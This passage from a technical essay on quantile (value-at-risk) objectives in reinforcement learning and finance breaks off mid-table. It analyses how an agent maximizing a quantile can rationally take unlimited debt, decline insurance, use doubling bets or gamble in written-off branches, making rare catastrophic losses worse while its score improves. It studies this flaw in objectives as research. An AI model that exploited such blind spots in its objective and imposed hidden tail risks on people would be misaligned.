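The distributional column shows a common shortcut, in which the agent learns return distributions as in distributional reinforcement learning but takes the action with the highest α-quantile instead of the highest mean. In the G and B example, this leads to the same policy as the faulty recursion, with a VaR of 0 instead of 12. The agent will make this mistake even if the learned distributions are perfectly accurate, because it uses the original level everywhere instead of updating it.

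Lim and Malik pointed out in 2022 that the greedy step in IQN, a well-known algorithm of this kind, has no clear criterion of optimality. VaR-Q-learning corrects this by choosing the best next action separately for each quantile level. Omitting this correction did little harm in cliffwalk, where the score without it was −9.20. In machine replacement, the score without it was −18.21, although −2.84 was possible and even the mean-maximizing policy scored −2.95.

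### How many episodes the agent needs

Regret measures how much the agent loses while it learns, which a convergence theorem does not limit. It is the best attainable quantile minus the quantile of the policy the agent used in each episode, summed over N episodes. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, proved such a bound for an agent that keeps a set of transition models compatible with its data and plans for the most favourable one. This optimism leads it to try actions it knows little about. For S states, A actions and T steps, the regret is at most of the order of

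(2/m)^(T+1) · T · √(S · A · N · T),

up to logarithmic factors. The margin m is the smallest jump in the relevant distribution functions. With m = 0.1 and 10 steps, the first factor is 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret can never exceed N · T, so the bound is informative only for an astronomically large number of episodes. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

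The exponential factor comes from compounding the worst-case sensitivity of a quantile at every step. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, removed it by planning with an average of the quantiles just below the target level:

(1/β) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, for u from α − β to α.

The buffer has width β. For the four-outcome distribution used at the beginning to define quantiles, with α = 0.10, a buffer of 0.05 gives an objective of 10, the same as the VaR. A buffer of 0.08 includes some of the −40 outcome and gives −8.75. A buffer of 0.10 covers the whole tail and gives −15, which is the CVaR. A wider buffer makes the objective less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities but moves it further from the VaR. The algorithm therefore starts with β = α and shrinks the buffer slowly, setting β = α / log(e +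 t) in episode t.

The regret then grows like T²√(S · A · N), plus a start-up term of order e^(α/ρ). Here ρ is the smallest difference, across all policies, between α and the probability of a return below the policy's quantile. In the G and B example, ρ is 0.09 − 0.0875 = 0.0025, so α/ρ is 36, and the buffer needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes to shrink below ρ. After a million episodes, the smoothed objective is still about −57 for gambling in both states and 10 for playing safe in both. An agent planning with it would reject the policy with the highest VaR because the loss of 100 lies inside the buffer. The loss of 1,000 is further down the distribution and still has no effect.

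Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there are problems where the regret is at least of the order of (T/ρ)√(A · N). In an example that follows their construction, α is 0.10, one action returns 0 with probability 0.09 and 100 otherwise, and every other action returns 0 with probability 0.11 and 100 otherwise. The VaR is 100 for the first action and 0 for the others, but the means are 91 and 89. Confusing the actions loses only 2 per episode for an agent that maximizes the mean but 100 for an agent with a quantile objective, which needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 trials to tell them apart. Exactly evaluating the smoothed quantile of a fixed policy is also PP-hard, as it is for the ordinary quantile.

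The experiment used a simplified planner on a problem in which a seller sees up to ten offers, each worth between 0 and 1, and must decide when to accept. The table shows how far the quantile fell short of an approximate optimum, summed over 2,000 episodes and averaged over three runs.

| Target level | Smoothed quantile method | UCBVI, an optimistic method for the mean | Best of the other methods |
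|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 9.13 | 114.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 2.79 | 56.38 |

None of the competing methods optimizes a quantile, so the comparison does not show how smoothing performs against QPO or VaR-Q-learning. For the cautious level of 0.1, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues report only the regret in the mean, which was 229.00, compared with 15.73 for UCBVI. The policy they show for this level accepts any first offer of at least 14 on a scale from 0 to 24, while the policy for 0.9 waits for an offer of 24. They report no outcomes below the quantile at any level. The seller cannot lose more than the value of the asset, so the test could not have revealed catastrophic losses in the tail.

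### Ranges of quantiles in language-model training

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the two-timescale method, to train language models on problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, the standard method it starts from, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

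RiskPO maximizes a weighted average over ranges of the score distribution, which Ren and colleagues call mixed value-at-risk even though it is not a single quantile. In the main experiments, the worst 20% of scores get extra weight, scores between the 20% and 80% quantiles get normal weight, and the top 20% get no weight. A single question scores only 0 or 1, so the method adds up the scores of five questions into a bundle. It tracks the two quantiles with the same kind of update as QPO.

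Unlike QPO, RiskPO accounts for how far a score falls short. Suppose the 20% and 80% quantiles of the bundle score are 2 and 4, and the worst scores get double weight. For bundles with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correct answers, the weights in the policy update are −6, −4, −2, −1, 0 and 0. If the objective were the 20% quantile alone, the weights would be −1, −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. RiskPO therefore distinguishes among the lowest scores, but gives the same weight to all scores at or above the 80% quantile.

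With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RiskPO solved an average of 46.65% of problems at the first attempt across six hard mathematics benchmarks. GRPO solved 40.41%, and DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, solved 43.87%. The largest gain over DAPO was on the 2024 AIME contest, from 26.6% to 33.3%, or two more of the 30 problems. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25% and GRPO averaged 66.55%. Without bundling, RiskPO's average on these two fell to 65.80%, so the change of objective alone does not explain the improvement.

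Ren and colleagues reported that, during training, the average over the worst 20% of scores was clearly higher under RiskPO than under GRPO, although the mean rewards were almost the same. This lower tail consists of hard questions that the model gets wrong, and the worst possible score is zero, so the result is evidence about learning from difficult problems rather than about avoiding very large losses.

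## When a quantile maximizer gains by making the tail worse

A quantile objective ignores the size of losses in the tail, but whether the agent makes them larger depends on what it gets in return. Take the earlier choice at α = 0.10 between a plan that loses 10 with probability 0.05 and a reckless plan that loses 1,000,000 with the same probability. There are three cases to keep apart:

- Indifference: both plans return 20 when all goes well, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.
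- Incentive: the reckless plan returns 20.01 when all goes well, so the agent chooses it.
- Accident: the plans tie, and the program that carries out the policy happens to pick the reckless one.

Indifference to the tail can easily become an incentive to reject protection against it. If insurance against the large loss were available for 0.01, buying it would lower the plan's VaR from 20 to 19.99, so the agent would decline. The same applies to any precaution that reduces the payoff in ordinary outcomes and helps only in the worst 10%.

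### The argument for an incentive

The argument that a quantile maximizer will seek out a worse tail has four premises:

1. Losses in the ignored tail cost the agent nothing.
2. Some available action trades larger losses there for gains elsewhere.
3. The agent can find that action.
4. Nothing else bounds the loss.

If all four premises are true, the agent can always gain by making the loss larger, so the objective has no maximum. If there is a bound but the other premises hold, the agent still makes the trade and stops at the bound.

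The first premise follows from the definition of VaR, but it applies only to the size of losses, not their probability. The agent therefore tries to reduce the probability of losses but not their size, and it will accept the risk of one huge loss to avoid several small ones whose combined probability is higher. The remaining premises depend on the environment and the agent's abilities.

### Ten states with a price for each

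The trade is easiest to see in a market with ten equally likely states, where the agent can buy a payment for each state separately. A payment of 1 costs 0.09 for each of nine states and 0.19 for the tenth. The tenth might be a crash, when money is scarce, so people will pay more in advance to receive money then. A payment of 1 in every state costs 9 × 0.09 + 0.19 = 1, so an agent with 100 can buy a sure payment of 100.

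At α = 0.10, the agent can ignore one state. It ignores the most expensive one, because that frees the most money, and buys a return of 100 / 0.81 = 123.5 in each of the others. The return falls below 123.5 with probability exactly 0.10, so the upper 0.10-quantile is 123.5. With the lower quantile, α would have to be slightly above 0.10 for the agent to ignore a state in this way.

If the agent is also allowed to owe money in the tenth state, it can sell payments there at 0.19 each. By promising to pay L, it gets

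(100 + 0.19 L) / 0.81

in each of the other nine states.

| Plan | Return in nine states | Return in the dearest state | VaR at 0.10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure return | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing in the dearest state | 123.5 | 0 | 123.5 | 111.1 |
| Debt of 1,000 | 358.0 | −1,000 | 358.0 | 222.2 |
| Debt of 10,000 | 2,469.1 | −10,000 | 2,469.1 | 1,222.2 |

Every unit of debt adds about 0.235 to the VaR, so without a floor on losses there is no best plan.

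The mean rises too, because the market pays a premium to anyone who bears losses in the tenth state. An agent that maximizes the mean would therefore also take on unlimited debt at these prices. If every state costs 0.10 instead, a quantile maximizer still gains from debt but an agent that maximizes the mean does not. The mean is 100 for any debt L, while the VaR is (100 + 0.1 L) / 0.9, which grows without limit. If buyers pay the agent only 0.05 for each unit it promises, and it still pays 0.10 for each unit it buys, a debt of 1,000 raises the VaR to 166.7 and lowers the mean to 50. A quantile maximizer would still want more debt, even though an agent that maximizes the mean would refuse the trade.

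*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) contains a related result about traders who care little about extreme losses. Such a trader's expected utility can rise without bound only if the expected utility of a risk-averse manager evaluating the same position falls without bound.

Such a trade can arise even in a market without a separate price for every state. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, describe a market with one safe bond and one that may default. Suppose the safe bond pays 2%. The risky bond pays 4% unless it defaults, which happens with probability 0.04 and causes a 58% loss. An agent with 100 borrows 900 at the safe rate and puts 1,000 into the risky bond. It ends with 122 if the bond does not default and owes 498 if it does. Compared with putting the 100 into the safe bond, this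 raises the VaR at α = 0.05 from 102 to 122 but lowers the mean from 102 to 97.2. Borrowing more raises the VaR further.

Baggiani and colleagues use this market to show that an investor who maximizes the mean under a VaR limit may take unlimited leverage. This requires the risky bond to have a higher mean return than the safe one. For a quantile maximizer to do the same, the risky bond needs only a positive extra yield and a default probability below α.

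### All-or-nothing payoffs

When losses have a floor, the best plan typically pays a fixed amount in most states and the lowest possible amount in the rest. The same pattern appears in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline* (Browne, 1997), which studies how an investor can maximize the probability of having a given amount of wealth by a given date. The optimal policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the market ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise. Because of the equivalence between VaR and shortfall probability, an agent that maximizes VaR solves the same problem, except that it also chooses the goal, picking the highest one it can miss with probability at most α.

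Föllmer and Leukert, in *Quantile Hedging*, considered a seller who has promised a payment that depends on the market. Covering the payment in every case may require a lot of capital, so they asked what a seller with less capital can do using a strategy that succeeds with high probability. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, identify this with Browne's problem. *Quantile hedging for basket derivatives* (2010) also treats the reverse problem of finding the smallest starting capital that covers the promise with probability at least 1 − α. In the ten-state market, a promise of 100 costs 100 to cover in every state and 81 to cover with probability 0.90.

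The seller can use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, to decide which states to leave uncovered. A test should reject a hypothesis on the observations with the highest ratio of likelihood under the alternative to likelihood under the hypothesis. Similarly, the seller should cover the states with the highest probability per unit of cost. *Optimal partial hedging in a discrete-time market as a knapsack problem* (2009) shows that with finitely many states, the remaining money may not be enough to cover the next state, and the choice becomes a knapsack problem. This complication doesn't arise in the ten-state market because all its states are equally likely.

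The lecture notes *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2013) describe the result as a hedge that pays the full promised amount in some states and nothing in the others. They also note the criticism that the criterion counts how often the hedge fails but not by how much. *On the shortfall risk control* (Barski, 2014) points out that optimal strategies of this kind carry a risk of bankruptcy, and adds a limit on the shortfall to remove it.

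Mi, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection under Range Value-at-Risk with Logarithmic Returns*, solve the problem for an investor who trades continuously and whose final wealth cannot be negative. Range value-at-risk averages the quantiles between two levels, and VaR is the limit as the two levels meet. In their numerical example, the safe interest rate is 5%, and the risky asset has a volatility of 15% and an expected excess return of 6% a year. An investor who starts with 100 can be sure of having 105.1 after one year. By their formula, the plan that maximizes VaR at α = 0.10 pays 129.6 with probability 0.90 and nothing otherwise. The most expensive tenth of the states accounts for 18.9% of the cost of a sure payment, almost the same share as the tenth state in the simple example.

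Mi and colleagues warn against reading this plan as protection against extreme losses, because it improves the chosen criterion by accepting larger losses in the states that don't count toward it. Their investor loses everything in the worst tenth of cases, and would lose more if the model allowed debt.

These payoffs are extreme because, when an investor weighs mean final wealth against a quantile-based risk measure, the objective is linear in the quantiles of wealth. The best solutions of a linear problem lie at the corners of the feasible set. *Dynamic growth-optimum portfolio choice under risk control* (Wei and Xu, 2021) explains in this way an earlier finding by He, Jin and Zhou that such investors tend to take infinite leverage.

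### How a series of bets creates the trade

An agent that acts in steps can often build an all-or-nothing payoff from ordinary bets. Suppose it has 100 and bets on red at roulette, which pays even money and wins 18 times out of 38. No single bet can raise its VaR at α = 0.10, because each loses with probability 0.526. But the agent can raise it by staking 6.67, doubling the stake after every loss, and stopping after its first win or fourth loss. It then gains 6.67 with probability 0.923 and loses all 100 with probability 0.077, which is below α.

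A win at any point leaves the agent with 106.67. Four straight losses cost 6.67 + 13.33 + 26.67 + 53.33 = 100 and occur with probability (20/38)⁴ = 0.077. The VaR is therefore 106.67, although the mean falls to 98.5. If the agent can borrow, it can multiply all the stakes. With a first stake of 100, its VaR is 200, and it loses 1,500 with probability 0.077.

This strategy is bold play, in which a gambler always stakes either everything or just enough to reach the goal. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that when even-money bets are unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of reaching a goal than bold play. A gambler with 50 who wants 100 succeeds 47% of the time with a single bet, but only about 0.5% of the time by betting 1 at a time. The casino keeps a share of every stake on average, so the gambler loses more on average over a long series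 of small bets.

The continuous-time investor also ends up making very large bets. Under Mi and colleagues' formula, an investor with one trading day left and wealth of 64.8, half the goal of 129.6, holds about 5,470 in the risky asset, or 84 times its remaining wealth. The position must be this large because the asset's price moves little in a day and the goal is still far away.

### Whether the agent can find the trade

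The exact methods search all policies, so they find the trade whenever it maximizes the quantile. The Q-learning algorithm of Hau and colleagues can also find it from samples when the problem is small. More powerful planning or learning therefore makes the trade more likely.

Whether weaker methods find a strategy that worsens the tail depends on the shape of the problem. In the bond market, a single number controls the position and every increase in borrowing raises the VaR, so simple trial and error is enough. In the ten-state market, the agent has to spread the money it frees over all nine cheaper states, because the VaR stays at 100 if all the money goes into one. In the example with states G and B, gradual learning can get stuck playing safe in both.

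The agent can benefit from the trade without knowing how large the loss would be. In the bond market, it only has to learn that a default is less likely than α. Its estimate of the loss from a default can be off by a factor of a thousand, and it will still choose the same position. The knapsack result implies that the best trade may be hard to compute when there are many states with different probabilities, but an agent can gain from a good trade without finding the best one.

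### Written-off branches and ties

In a sequential problem, the agent may reach the tail that its objective ignores and have to choose what to do there. In the G and B example, depending on α, the agent either has an incentive to make the tail worse or may do so by accident. It reaches B with probability 0.05, where it can take a safe return of 0 or a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.2 and loses 1,000 otherwise.

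The agent has to gamble in G to achieve a VaR of 12. Its total shortfall probability is then 0.0875 if it also gambles in B and 0.0975 if it plays safe there.

| Level α | Playing safe in B | Gambling in B | What the objective implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Best VaR is 10 | Best VaR is 12 | The agent strictly prefers the gamble |
| 0.10 | Best VaR is 12 | Best VaR is 12 | The two actions tie |

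At α = 0.09, the agent has an incentive to take a 4% chance of losing 1,000, because this is the only way to raise its VaR from 10 to 12. At α = 0.10, it gains nothing from the gamble. It could play safe in branch B without lowering the quantile, and the mean would be 6.08 instead of −33.72.

An agent that follows the standard rules for carrying out the policy takes the gamble anyway. The greedy procedure of Li and colleagues and the updating rule of Hau and colleagues both give B a level of 0.80, at which the gamble has the higher VaR. Both rules achieve the best VaR at the start, but neither includes a check for a safer way to achieve it.

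If the gamble in B pays 5 instead of 20, the agent can't reach 12 from B at all, so it has to write B off. It can still secure a VaR of 12 at α = 0.10, and nothing it does in B can change that. The level in B is now 1, and the two methods define the value at level 1 differently:

- Li and colleagues define the quantile at level 1 as the highest possible return. Their rule compares a best case of 5 with a best case of 0 and gambles, with an 80% chance of losing 1,000.
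- For Hau and colleagues, the value at level 1 is infinite for every action, so the choice may depend on the order in which the program lists the actions.

In both cases, a convention that is harmless for computing the best VaR determines how the agent behaves after bad news. The problem is easy to miss in testing because the agent reaches written-off branches with a total probability of at most α, and its actions there don't change any score based on the quantile.

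A designer can prevent these accidents with a second criterion, such as choosing the policy with the highest mean among those with the best VaR. But the agent has to apply it to the whole plan, not break each tie separately when it reaches a state. Gambling in both states leaves 0.0125 of the budget unused at α = 0.10, and switching to the safe action in B uses 0.01 of that. If the plan contained two states like B and the same unused budget, the agent could play safe in only one of them. At α = 0.09, only 0.0025 of the budget is unused, so the agent has no tie to break and the second criterion has no effect.

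### Objections based on a smaller level or bounded rewards

Choosing a smaller α helps when something else limits the loss. In the market of Mi and colleagues, an investor who maximizes VaR initially holds 2.22 times its wealth in the risky asset at α = 0.10, but only 0.43 times at α = 0.01. The payoff also becomes less tempting, falling from 129.6 to 108.0, but the investor still ends with nothing in the worst 1% of cases.

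When the agent can borrow, a smaller α can make losses rarer but larger, and only α = 0 removes the ignored tail. At α = 0.01, the roulette player has to be able to survive seven losses in a row, because the probability of a losing streak doesn't fall below 0.01 until the eighth loss. To gain the same 6.67 as before, it has to risk 1,700 instead of 100. The probability of ruin falls from 0.077 to 0.006, but the expected loss from ruin rises from 7.7 to 10.0.

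Another objection is that real learning systems have bounded rewards. Hau and colleagues, for example, assume that every reward lies between two fixed numbers. A maximum then exists, but the agent may go all the way to the bound to reach it. If the debt in the ten-state market cannot exceed 1,000, the agent owes exactly 1,000. Baggiani and colleagues make a similar point about borrowing limits, which often restore a best portfolio, but by restricting the trades rather than through the objective.

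A bound protects people only if it limits the actual harm and they can tolerate a loss of that size. Setting the reward for every disaster to −1,000 limits the agent's recorded loss but not the damage. It may even prevent any second criterion the designer adds from distinguishing a moderate disaster from an extreme one.

### Catastrophes that also lower the quantile

A catastrophe counts against the agent when its probability exceeds α, and small risks can accumulate past that limit. Suppose an agent can take an independent 4% risk of ruin every year for ten years, and α = 0.10 applies to the total return. Taking the risk twice gives a 7.8% chance of ruin, and taking it three times gives 11.5%, so the agent can take it at most twice without ruin counting against it. Taking it every year would give a 34% chance.

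A static objective over a long episode therefore limits how often the agent takes such risks, but not how large each one is, so the agent may make two enormous bets instead of ten moderate ones. The agent may also look for risks that produce losses together. If a single event, such as a crash with a 4% probability, would cause all the losses, the agent can take all ten positions and still use only 4 percentage points of the loss probability the objective allows.

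A quantile maximizer counts damage that also appears in ordinary outcomes, so its incentive to make the tail worse applies to harms that are rare and largely confined to the tail it ignores. Severe accidents often fit this description, since a precaution can cost money every day and make no visible difference for years.

### Where the incentive disappears

Some environments offer no profitable trade, even though losses in the tail are free. Suppose the agent chooses a portfolio once and all returns are normally distributed. If it holds an amount π of an asset with expected excess return b and volatility σ, the gain in VaR at α = 0.10 is

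π (b − 1.28 σ).

The agent invests only if the Sharpe ratio, b/σ, is above 1.28. At α = 0.01, the threshold is 2.33. Baggiani and colleagues prove a more general result for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with heavier tails. Whether a risk constraint limits leverage in a market with such returns depends on whether the highest available Sharpe ratio is below a threshold set by the risk measure.

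In a normal distribution, the agent cannot make the worst 10% of outcomes worse without also moving the 0.10 quantile. It can separate the two only if it can change the shape of the distribution. The market of Mi and colleagues has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, far below the threshold, but the investor can turn the market's returns into an all-or-nothing payoff by trading continuously. So if an agent cannot gain by worsening the tail in a single decision, that is poor evidence that it will not find a way to do so over many decisions.

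The incentive can also disappear if the agent must re-evaluate the quantile before every step and knows this in advance. At the last spin of the roulette wheel, it refuses to bet because its probability of losing, 0.526, exceeds 0.10. At the spin before, it knows that it will not bet on the last one, so it faces the same choice and refuses again. By the same reasoning, it never bets. This is the discrete counterpart of He and colleagues' result that an investor with α below 0.5 holds no risky assets in equilibrium.

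Repeated evaluation does not help if the trade needs only one step, as in the bond market, where a default has a probability of only 0.04. It works in roulette because each bet on its own is more likely to fail than α allows. Timing also matters for external limits. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that VaR limits can restrain traders who care little about extreme losses if a risk manager imposes the limits throughout the trading period, but not if the manager imposes them only once.

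## What happens when value-at-risk is a limit on an investor

Most institutions that use VaR pursue profit and use VaR to limit the risk they may take. In economic models, the investor maximizes expected utility, which takes the size of losses into account, and the quantile appears only as a constraint. The investor therefore has much less incentive to accept larger extreme losses for a better quantile than one who maximizes the quantile itself. But in the best-known model, the limit still makes the worst outcomes somewhat worse than they would be without it.

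### Good, intermediate and worst states

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), study an investor who trades continuously until a fixed date. The market is complete, which means that trading can produce any payoff the investor can afford, however it depends on the market. Final wealth W cannot be negative, and each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. The investor's problem is to

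maximize E[u(W)] subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W < K) ≤ α,

where W₀ is initial wealth and K is a floor. The state price ξ is today's price of one unit of money in a given state of the market, divided by the probability of that state. In the earlier market with ten equally likely states, ξ was 0.19 / 0.10 = 1.9 in the most expensive state and 0.9 in the others. States with a high ξ are bad times for the market.

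The last condition requires VaR_α(W) to be at least K. It has no effect at α = 1, while at α = 0 the investor's final wealth must be at least K in every state, which is known as portfolio insurance.

Without the limit, the investor buys wealth in each state until its marginal utility equals its cost, u′(W) = yξ. The multiplier y is higher when the budget is tighter. To include the limit, we can add a bonus b for every state in which wealth reaches the floor, and then maximize separately in each state:

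u(W) − yξW + b · 1{W ≥ K}.

In some states the investor would end above K anyway, so the bonus costs nothing. In the others, the investor has to give up some utility to raise wealth to K, and this sacrifice grows with ξ. The investor therefore pays for the floor up to some price and gives up on it in the more expensive states. The right bonus is the one that leaves states with a total probability of α below the floor. The solution has three regions:

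- In good states, the investor follows u′(W) = yξ and ends above the floor.
- In intermediate states, the investor ends exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor follows u′(W) = yξ again and has no protection.

Basak and Shapiro prove that any policy of this form is optimal when the limit binds. The uninsured states depend only on α and the distribution of state prices, so they are the same whatever the investor's risk aversion.

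### How much worse the worst states become

In the paper's main illustration, the investor has logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon and a floor of 90% of initial wealth. The interest rate is 5%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.4 and α is 0.01. With an initial wealth of 100, the paper's formulas give the following results.

| | No limit | VaR limit | Portfolio insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a good state (ξ = 0.7) | 142.9 | 127.6 | 124.3 |
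| Wealth in an intermediate state (ξ = 1.5) | 66.7 | 90 | 90 |
| Wealth in one of the worst states (ξ = 2.5) | 40.0 | 35.7 | 90 |
| Probability of ending below 90 | 0.278 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average shortfall below 90, over all states | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of states | 39.5 | 35.3 | 90 |

The investor pays for the floor in the intermediate states by accepting about 11% less wealth in both the good and the worst states than an investor with no limit would have. The limit allows wealth in the worst states to fall by any amount, but the investor does not cut it to zero, as a pure quantile maximizer would, because the last units of wealth are too valuable.

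Basak and Shapiro also prove a general result for investors with constant relative risk aversion, who invest the same share of their wealth however rich they are, in a market with a constant interest rate and Sharpe ratio. The VaR limit never reduces these investors' average shortfall below the highest wealth in the worst region, which is about 40 in the example. The theorem does not cover the shortfall below the floor, which the limit cuts by about nine tenths in the example.

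In their calculations, the VaR limit raised the present value of losses in the worst states modestly, by 1% to 10% across the levels of risk aversion, horizons and values of α that they tried. They also report losses two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under a limit on expected losses.

### Betting near the deadline

The investor must sometimes take large positions to produce this payoff, because final wealth drops from 90 to about 40 at the boundary between the intermediate and the worst states. If the market is near that boundary shortly before the deadline, a small price movement determines whether the investor ends with 90 or about 40.

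Suppose the only risky asset is a stock with a volatility of 25%. Without a limit, the investor always holds 1.6 times current wealth in the stock. With five weeks left, the market has done badly and ξ is 2.2. By Basak and Shapiro's formula, the investor with the VaR limit has wealth of about 64 and holds about 277 in the stock, or 4.3 times wealth. The probability of ending below 90 is now 42%. This does not violate the limit, because the limit applies only to the probability measured at the start.

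At that date, the investor with the limit holds a larger share of wealth in the stock than an unconstrained investor in only about 2% of cases. In most other cases, the limit reduces risk-taking or hardly affects it. A smaller α, a higher floor or less remaining time makes the deviation larger when it occurs.

### Effects on market volatility

When many investors have such limits, their trades can move prices. Basak and Shapiro model an economy in which some investors have a VaR limit and others don't. All of them have logarithmic utility and live beyond the date at which the limit applies. Basak and Shapiro prove that before this date, the limit makes the stock market more volatile when dividends are below a certain threshold and less volatile when they are above it.

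The supply of shares is fixed, and in this model the interest rate and the Sharpe ratio are constant, so volatility adjusts until total demand equals supply. When investors with a value-at-risk limit want to bet heavily on stocks, volatility rises until the others are willing to hold fewer shares. Portfolio insurers never have this effect, because they don't increase the fraction of their portfolio in stocks above the unconstrained level.

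*The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, changes one feature of Basak and Shapiro's model, in which all the limited investors drop the limit on the same day, making prices jump. Berkelaar and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they ended the model on the day the limit applies and had investors value both consumption before that day and the wealth they have left.

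They then computed the distribution of stock returns in an economy where half the investors have a VaR limit, setting the growth and volatility of dividends from US stock data for 1980 to 1999. The limit generally reduced volatility and made moderate losses less likely. In some settings, however, it made extreme losses more likely:

- With a floor of 95% of initial wealth and α = 0.05, returns below −25% became more likely than in an economy without limits.
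- With a floor of 99% and α = 0.01, returns below −30% became more likely.
- When investors cared more about consumption during the period, they had more trouble meeting the limit after losses, took more risk and produced a much thicker lower tail.

So a limit can cause harm if it is too loose or very tight. These results were calculated from a model with realistic dividends and do not show what investors with VaR limits did.

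### Limits that are recomputed continually

Trading firms usually measure VaR every day over a short period, instead of once over a whole year. Domenico Cuoco, Hua He and Sergei Isaenko, in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008), model a limit that the firm continually re-evaluates as conditions change. They find that a trader with such a limit always takes less risk than one without and is less likely to suffer extreme losses.

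The result assumes that the asset's price follows a lognormal process, so it moves without jumps and cannot fall to zero. It also assumes that, at each moment, the firm projects VaR over a short window as if the trader kept the same proportion of wealth in each asset, and that this VaR may not exceed a fixed fraction of current wealth.

In effect, the firm limits the size of the position. Suppose the ten-day 99% VaR may not exceed 5% of wealth, and the stock has a volatility of 25% and an expected excess return of 10% a year. If the risk manager holds the position fixed for the projection and ignores interest, a position of 100 has a VaR of about

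2.33 × 25 × √0.04 − 10 × 0.04 = 11.2,

where 0.04 is ten trading days as a fraction of a year. An investor with 100 may then hold about 45 in the stock. With 64 left and five weeks to go, the same investor may hold about 29, whereas the single limit set at the start allowed 277.

Replacing VaR with CVaR would not change much here. Cuoco and colleagues show that in their model any limit on CVaR has an equivalent limit on VaR. In the example, a limit of about 5.8% of wealth on ten-day CVaR allows the same position of 45. Both measures work because, over the short window, the trader can change the size of the position but not the shape of its return distribution.

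Repeating the limit may not be enough without this restriction. For example, if a firm sets a new annual limit every January, a trader can still make large bets in December. Basak and Shapiro say the optimal policy kept the same structure when they applied the limit repeatedly over time, though they do not give the details.

Traders can also escape a continual limit by using derivatives. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse argue in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* that if traders care little about extreme losses, such a limit, even one on CVaR, restrains them only if they hold the underlying assets themselves. With derivatives, they can keep renewing options that usually pay a little and very rarely lose a great deal. Each new option satisfies the limit when they buy it.

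### Assets that jump or default

Changing the assumptions about prices can weaken or strengthen the original objection to VaR limits. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* keeps a VaR limit but allows sudden jumps in prices. The investor then moves closer to portfolio insurance, which reduces the problem of larger losses in the worst states. However, underestimating the jump risk leads to violations of the limit.

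Barucci and Cosso (2011), in *Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset*, obtain a less favourable result for a continual limit. The asset in their model becomes more volatile as its price falls, and the price can reach zero and stay there. They compare an investor who has no limit with one whose limit does not bind yet but may later. For most of the parameters they tried, investors who are more cautious than one with logarithmic utility take more risk now because the limit may bind later, while bolder investors take less.

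The effect reverses when default is very likely. It is also small, because Barucci and Cosso could solve the problem only for investors with nearly logarithmic utility, and the effect is zero when utility is exactly logarithmic. They derived a formula for the difference between the two investors' holdings and determined its sign numerically, so their result is less general than a theorem about all cautious investors. But it shows that the conclusion of Cuoco and colleagues depends on how the asset behaves.

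Barucci and Cosso also describe a 2006 model by Markus Leippold and co-authors in which the asset's expected return and volatility both change randomly. A continual limit had an ambiguous effect in that model, and in some examples banks increased their exposure when volatility was high.

### What happened in 1998

Banks and hedge funds suffered large losses in August 1998, during the Russian financial crisis. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model could explain these losses, because many of these institutions used VaR and the market was unusually volatile. In their model, investors near the boundary of the worst states buy stocks, hoping to reach the floor.

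*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) describes the opposite behaviour. A rise in the volatility of some assets from 16 to 40 put many institutions over their risk limits. Because they used similar models, they sold risky assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further and made trading harder.

This account fits a continually recomputed limit better than a single limit set in advance. If volatility rises from 16% to 40% and the limit stays the same, the largest permitted position shrinks by about 60%. The limit protects each institution from its own bets but can force many institutions to sell at the same time. Cuoco and colleagues' result concerns one trader, so it does not rule out such simultaneous selling.

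Neither explanation of the 1998 losses includes records of individual trades, so the crisis does not show which mechanism mattered more. Daníelsson also points out that banks have good reason to reduce their exposure after a shock even without regulation. In the 1987 crash, many investors using portfolio insurance tried to make the same trades, although regulation played no direct role.

### When the market has only a few states

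The solution with three regions relies on a market with a continuous range of states, in which the investor can leave a probability of exactly α uninsured. *Optimal Portfolio Allocation Under the Probabilistic VaR Constraint* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2007) shows that a market with a finite number of states can behave differently.

In one of their examples, with the amounts scaled up to avoid fractions, an investor with wealth of 24 and logarithmic utility can buy payoffs in two states. State 1 has a probability of 2/3, and each unit of payoff costs 1/3. State 2 has a probability of 1/3, and each unit costs 1/4. The floor is 69 and α is 0.70, so the investor must reach the floor in at least one state. The certainty equivalent in the table is the sure amount that gives the same expected utility as the plan.

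| Plan | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 48 | 32 | 41.9 |
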